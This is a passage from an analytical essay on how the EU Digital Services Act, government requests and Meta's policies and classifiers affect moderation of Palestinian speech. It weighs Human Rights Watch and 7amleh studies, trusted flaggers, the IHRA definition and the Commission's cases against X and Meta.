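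These requests are more closely tied to removals than Breton's letters, because they named particular posts and the platforms usually took those posts down. The compliance rate does not show that the posts were lawful. Many may have glorified the attack. Outsiders cannot check, because Meta does not tell users when a government asked for a removal or count such requests in its transparency reports. The requests were also few compared with the 795,000 items Meta dealt with in three days.

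The 249 German terrorism orders that Domínguez de Olazábal cites are even fewer, but their one-hour deadline gives companies little time to consider context.

Human Rights Watch gives more weight to Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta bases its list of banned organisations heavily on American terrorism designations, which include Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, both political movements with armed wings. At the time of the research, Meta prohibited "praise" and "substantive support" of these groups. It allowed news reporting and neutral discussion, but told moderators to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear. Human Rights Watch found hundreds of cases in which Meta had acted against neutral mentions of Hamas. In one, Instagram removed a repost of a Turkish broadcaster's report that quoted Gaza's health ministry on an Israeli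 order to evacuate a children's hospital.

These problems predate the Digital Services Act. After the violence of May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, which reported in 2022 that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. It also found that Palestinians were more likely to break Meta's rules on dangerous organisations because Hamas governs Gaza.

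In the cases that Human Rights Watch collected, Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which Breton had not raised with the company. In hundreds of these cases, Facebook or Instagram had removed comments such as "Free Palestine" or "Ceasefire Now" as spam. A system built to detect repeated messages could easily flag a popular slogan as spam without any political pressure. Meta also told Human Rights Watch that it cannot always review everything during a conflict.

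In a passage about government requests, Human Rights Watch said that authorities outside Israel "may also be requesting" removals and quoted the demand for vigilance in Breton's letter to Zuckerberg. It did not link any of its 1,050 cases to the letter. It also reported that, according to Meta, only users in the EU could appeal when the company reduced the reach of their posts.

### 7amleh's studies of 2026

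7amleh has since published a much larger collection of cases. In *The Platformicide of Palestine* (2026), Cristiano, a conflict researcher at Utrecht University, analysed 3,520 reports that Facebook and Instagram users submitted to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. He coined "platformicide" for what he describes as the structural and intentional erasure of Palestinians from Meta's platforms.

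His figures suggest causes that predate Breton's letters. About 55% of the cases occurred before 7 October 2023, nearly all of them before the Act's duties applied to Meta. Cases averaged about 58 a month before the attack and 60 afterwards. The monthly average shows no sign of a lasting jump after the letters, but it can't establish whether wrongful removals became more common, because it depends on how many people know about 7or and bother to report.

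Cristiano could identify the rule that Meta had applied in only 1,144 cases, about a third of the total. In 57% of those, it was the rule on dangerous organisations. That share fell from 63% before 7 October to 48% afterwards, which one would not expect if European pressure over terrorist content had become the main cause. But the drop may mean little, because the rule is unknown in two-thirds of cases. Meta's most common measure was suspending accounts (34% of cases), followed by restricting them (30%) and removing individual posts (25%).

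The strongest sign that Meta's moderation became less accurate comes from its replies to 7amleh, which belongs to a programme that lets selected organisations raise cases with the company. Before 7 October, Meta acknowledged an incorrect removal in 14 cases, or 0.8% of 7amleh's appeals. Afterwards, it acknowledged one in 248 cases, or 23%. Cristiano concludes that moderation became more error-prone during the war, which fits what Meta told the Oversight Board about its thresholds. Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, or 7amleh may have submitted stronger cases. Cristiano's counts of restored posts and accounts are less useful because they conflict. He reports 926 restorations in one finding, but 17 before 7 October and 330 after it in another.

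The main limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the sample consists of people who believed Meta had wronged them. It cannot show whether Meta treats Palestinian posts worse than others. Only 620 reports included a screenshot of both Meta's decision and the content that prompted it, so in most cases his team could not tell from the screenshots whether the removal was justified. The data support his account of recurring errors better than his claim that the erasure is intentional.

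*Solidarity Censored*, which 7amleh published in September 2026, focuses more on European governments. It covers France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from 7 October 2023 to the end of 2025. It combines legal analysis and case studies with a survey and interviews with affected users, civil society groups, lawyers and technology industry workers. Including industry workers is sensible because they sometimes know why a company tightened its rules, which users cannot see.

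7amleh attributes the restrictions to a combination of company policies, national laws, regulatory pressure, politics and government requests, and says some users censor themselves or withdraw from public debate as a result. The Digital Services Act cannot be the common cause of all the restrictions described, because one of the six countries, the United Kingdom, is outside the EU and has its own online safety law.

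Nashif's statements reflect the difference between the two studies. In June, commenting on Cristiano's findings, he blamed "deeper structural bias and racism within Meta's moderation systems", as 7amleh reported. In September he said that "platform policies, state pressure, and legal frameworks combine" to restrict legitimate speech. He did not mention Breton's letters in either statement. The second fits the evidence from 2023 better, when the surge in violent posts, Israeli requests and Meta's existing rules all added pressure to remove posts. But it is harder to test, because he did not say how much each pressure contributed. 7amleh says that the Act's transparency rules still reveal little about removals requested by governments. Researchers would need records of those removals to separate the effects of these pressures.

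## What 7amleh wants from enforcement, and what has happened

7amleh has asked for those records since 2024 and wants EU officials to use the Digital Services Act to get them. It is not campaigning to repeal the Act. When it launched *Solidarity Censored* in September 2026, 7amleh urged national governments and the Commission to strengthen enforcement, and said the Act gives users and civil society "important tools" to appeal unfair decisions. In the same announcement, Nashif called on governments, EU bodies and the companies to protect free speech more strongly, so that advocates of Palestinian rights are not "disproportionately silenced".

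The demands have grown firmer over time. In April 2024 Domínguez de Olazábal asked platforms to voluntarily disclose informal requests from government units. A year later, in a joint position paper with RNW Media (2025), a Dutch media development organisation, 7amleh asked the EU to require platforms to report all state requests. The two groups also wanted the EU to investigate how platforms respond to disproportionate requests about Palestinian content. They wrote that civil society groups had documented that pressure under the Act "often leads to" over-removal, but the only source they cited was 7amleh's 2024 paper, which had been more tentative.

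In 2026, 7amleh also called for meaningful human oversight of AI-driven moderation. The Act partly meets this demand by requiring qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, but it does not require a person to check an automated removal beforehand.

### Risk assessments and people outside the EU

Domínguez de Olazábal wanted very large platforms to cover conflicts such as the one in Israel and Palestine in their annual risk assessments, and to consider people who are harmed by their services but do not use them. She also wanted platforms to explain how they had changed their recommendation systems after 7 October, so that auditors and the Commission could examine the changes.

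The Act requires platforms to assess systemic risks "in the Union". As she acknowledged, a risk may begin elsewhere but must have a connection to people in the EU. That connection is easy to show for some removals. In January 2026 TikTok removed the account of Bisan Odeh, a popular journalist in Gaza, then restored it on the day 7amleh raised the case, according to its mid-year report (7amleh (2026)). Such a mistake deprives Europeans of a source of news, and the Act lists media freedom among the rights platforms must consider. The connection would be harder to show for a Palestinian whose posts have no European audience.

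Platforms also write these assessments themselves. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed the risks of Grok, the chatbot built into the service. If X can leave out part of its own product, it is unlikely to examine effects on Palestinians unless the Commission insists.

Domínguez de Olazábal asked the Commission to regularly consult digital rights groups outside the EU, not only during crises. The Act's preamble encourages platforms to involve affected groups in their assessments, but nothing obliges the Commission to consult organisations abroad. The Commission could start without a change in the law.

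### Trusted flaggers and the definition of antisemitism

Domínguez de Olazábal feared that national regulators would appoint trusted flaggers that treat criticism of Israel as antisemitic. Her concern was the legally non-binding working definition of antisemitism that the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2016. Several of its examples of antisemitism concern Israel, including the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour.

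She argued that public bodies across the EU apply the definition as if it were law, and that people use it to restrict advocacy for Palestinian rights. She described a 2020 online event, attended by Jourová and some platforms, where a central message was that the Act should encourage companies to adopt the definition. The final Act does not mention it.

Supporters of the definition reply that it explicitly excludes criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country, and that it tells readers to consider the overall context. They also argue that moderators need such examples because antisemites often write "Zionists" when they mean Jews. The first two points are a good answer to the charge that the definition bans criticism of Israel, but they are less reassuring about moderation at scale, where a reviewer or classifier may have little context beyond one short post.

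The Act limits the danger somewhat. A trusted flagger must explain why a post is illegal, and matching an IHRA example does not make a post illegal. The platform decides for itself what to do, although it may remove a lawful post under its terms of service. Domínguez de Olazábal worried that regulators would automatically appoint groups that already reported hate speech under the EU's voluntary code, some of which embrace the IHRA definition. But each applicant must show expertise, independence from platforms and a record of accurate, objective work, and regulators can withdraw trusted flagger status. She gave no example of a lawful post that a platform removed after a notice from one of these groups.

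She was also worried about the police, who can become trusted flaggers for terrorist content under the Act's preamble. She suggested that Israel's Cyber Unit might ask European authorities to flag posts on its behalf. The Commission has since drafted guidelines on trusted flaggers (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). In July 2026 EFF argued that police should generally not receive the status, since they can already issue formal orders and platforms might treat their notices as orders.

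7amleh wants regulators to consider giving trusted flagger status to groups that understand the Palestinian context. Small organisations may struggle with the work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed trusted flaggers and found that accreditation can be cumbersome and that their resources have not grown with their workload. Only bodies established in an EU member state can apply, so 7amleh, which is based in Haifa, would need a European partner or branch. The status would help with only part of its work, because trusted flaggers can report incitement but gain no power to have wrongly removed posts restored.

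### Government requests, data and appeals

Platforms must publish figures on the orders they receive from authorities in member states. Domínguez de Olazábal pointed out that this duty does not explicitly cover requests in which an official only says that a post breaks the company's rules, which is how the Cyber Unit works. RNW Media and 7amleh cite leaked data showing that Meta removed more than 90,000 posts at Israel's request. If platforms regularly disclosed such requests, researchers would not have to rely on leaks for the numbers, but they would still need to see the posts to judge whether Meta was right to remove them.

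Under the Act, researchers can ask very large platforms for access to public data, or apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. Posts that a platform has removed are no longer public, so a study of wrongful removals would usually require an application through a regulator. That route opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and study risks in the EU, so 7amleh would probably have to work with a university, as it did with Utrecht for Cristiano's study. RNW Media and 7amleh want this access to cover moderation in war zones. Domínguez de Olazábal also asked platforms to stop citing trade secrets to justify withholding data.

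Users who lose an internal appeal can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator, or go to court. The platform must engage with the settlement body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported that platforms make legal remedies hard to access and found shortcomings in the settlement bodies.

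Domínguez de Olazábal encouraged people affected by removals to complain under the Act, noting that they need not be EU citizens. But they must be in the EU to complain to a national regulator, so Palestinians in Gaza cannot use that procedure. She also wrote that organisations outside the EU may represent users, but the Act guarantees that right only for non-profit bodies formed under a member state's law. 7amleh has begun to look beyond complaints, and in May 2026 it held its first meeting on strategic litigation, in Brussels.

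### Fewer wrongful removals and more action against incitement

In October 2023 7amleh called on technology companies to stop disproportionately censoring Palestinians and to act against hate speech and incitement directed at them. It had built its own classifier to find such posts in Hebrew. In a briefing on the war, 7amleh said the classifier had identified more than 590,000 cases of hateful or violent content since 6 October, most of them on X.

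That figure has the same weakness as the platforms' automated removals, because it counts posts that a model classified as hateful. If one in five classifications were wrong, for example, the total would include 118,000 mistakes. Even the correctly classified posts would not all be illegal in the EU. The count is a reason to investigate X's moderation in Hebrew, but it would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

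The two demands are consistent, because a platform can remove a call to burn down a village and leave up "Ceasefire Now" under the same rule. They are harder to meet together when the platform relies on a classifier of limited accuracy. If Meta lowered its removal threshold for Hebrew posts, it would catch more incitement against Palestinians but also remove more lawful posts by Israelis, such as angry political comments or footage of the Hamas attack.

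Better classifiers can help platforms remove fewer lawful posts and miss less incitement. Business for Social Responsibility found in 2022 that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta has since built one, and platforms should at least have an equivalent tool in each language. Using the same threshold for both is not enough, since one tool may be less accurate than the other. A platform should measure how many lawful posts it removes and how much incitement it misses in each language, then have people review the uncertain cases.

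Even then, it could not make every measure equal. In the worked example above, the share of removals that were wrongful halved when rule-breaking posts became more common, although the classifier still removed the same proportion of lawful posts. The same gap would appear between two language communities with different amounts of incitement, so a platform has to say which measure it is trying to equalize.

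The Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but neither Arabic nor Hebrew is one. 7amleh could usefully ask for the same figures for both languages, which would be a fairly modest demand.

Better error control would resolve cases where everyone agrees the platform made a mistake, but not disagreements about what counts as hatred. German authorities, for instance, have treated "From the river to the sea" as a Hamas slogan, while many protesters use it to call for Palestinian freedom. Someone has to decide how to label such a post before anyone can calculate an error rate.

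### The proceedings against X and other enforcement

Domínguez de Olazábal hoped that the Commission's proceedings against X, which began in December 2023, would clarify some of her concerns. So far the Commission has decided only the parts of the case least related to the October letters.

| Subject of the 2023 proceedings | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from illegal content, and the handling of notices | No decision |
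| Measures against information manipulation, including user-written Community Notes | No decision |
| Paid blue checkmarks | Breach found in December 2025 |
| Public archive of advertisements | Breach found in December 2025 |
| Researchers' access to public data | Breach found in December 2025 |

The Commission fined X €120 million for the three breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It has therefore neither confirmed nor withdrawn the suspicions about illegal content that Breton raised with Musk. Three years later, nobody outside the case can say whether X mishandled the notices he mentioned.

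In January 2026 the Commission widened the 2023 case to cover more of X's recommendation systems. It also opened a separate investigation into Grok, which users had prompted to make sexualised images of real people, including children, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That investigation concerns illegal content unrelated to the war. It was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

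The fine has led to some progress on data access. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. Researchers could then study incitement on X more easily, but the plan does not cover posts that X has removed.

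By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had fined X and two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, but it had not fined any company for removing lawful posts. The finding closest to 7amleh's concern came in October 2025, when the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. That would matter to someone who posted war footage to document an attack, because whether a post breaks the rules can depend on its purpose. The Commission had not issued a final decision against Meta by November 2026.

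The Commission's latest findings concern material that platforms fail to control. On 3 December it provisionally found that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements, and said the company should detect and act on them more effectively (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission has good reasons to pursue scams, but a company looking at its record would still see more risk in leaving harmful material up than in removing too much.

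### Breton's last letter and the American campaign against the Act

On 12 August 2024, hours before Musk's live conversation with Trump on X, Breton published another letter to Musk. He warned about the amplification of harmful content around events with large audiences, mentioned the recent riots in Britain and raised the possibility of interim measures. He again blurred the line between harmful and illegal content.

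The Commission distanced itself from the letter the next day, when a spokesperson said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president, Ursula von der Leyen, or the other commissioners. In 2023 an official had defended his earlier letters as proper enforcement. Breton resigned in September 2024, saying that von der Leyen had pressed France to nominate someone else for the next Commission. He did not attribute his resignation to the letter, so it is weak evidence of whether the Commission had accepted the criticism of his methods.

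US politicians have since used such episodes to argue against the whole Act. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee call it a foreign censorship law. The committee's Democrats replied that their colleagues had created a false impression that member states and trusted flaggers force platforms to consider and remove large amounts of content. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton from the United States, along with HateAid's two leaders and others it accused of promoting censorship.

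7amleh shares the Republicans' concern that officials can press companies into removing lawful speech, but it wants a different remedy. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to its fine. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). 7amleh, by contrast, wants the Commission to pay more attention to what those companies do outside Europe. The fine that the department wants annulled was partly for obstructing researchers, whose access to data 7amleh has been trying to expand.
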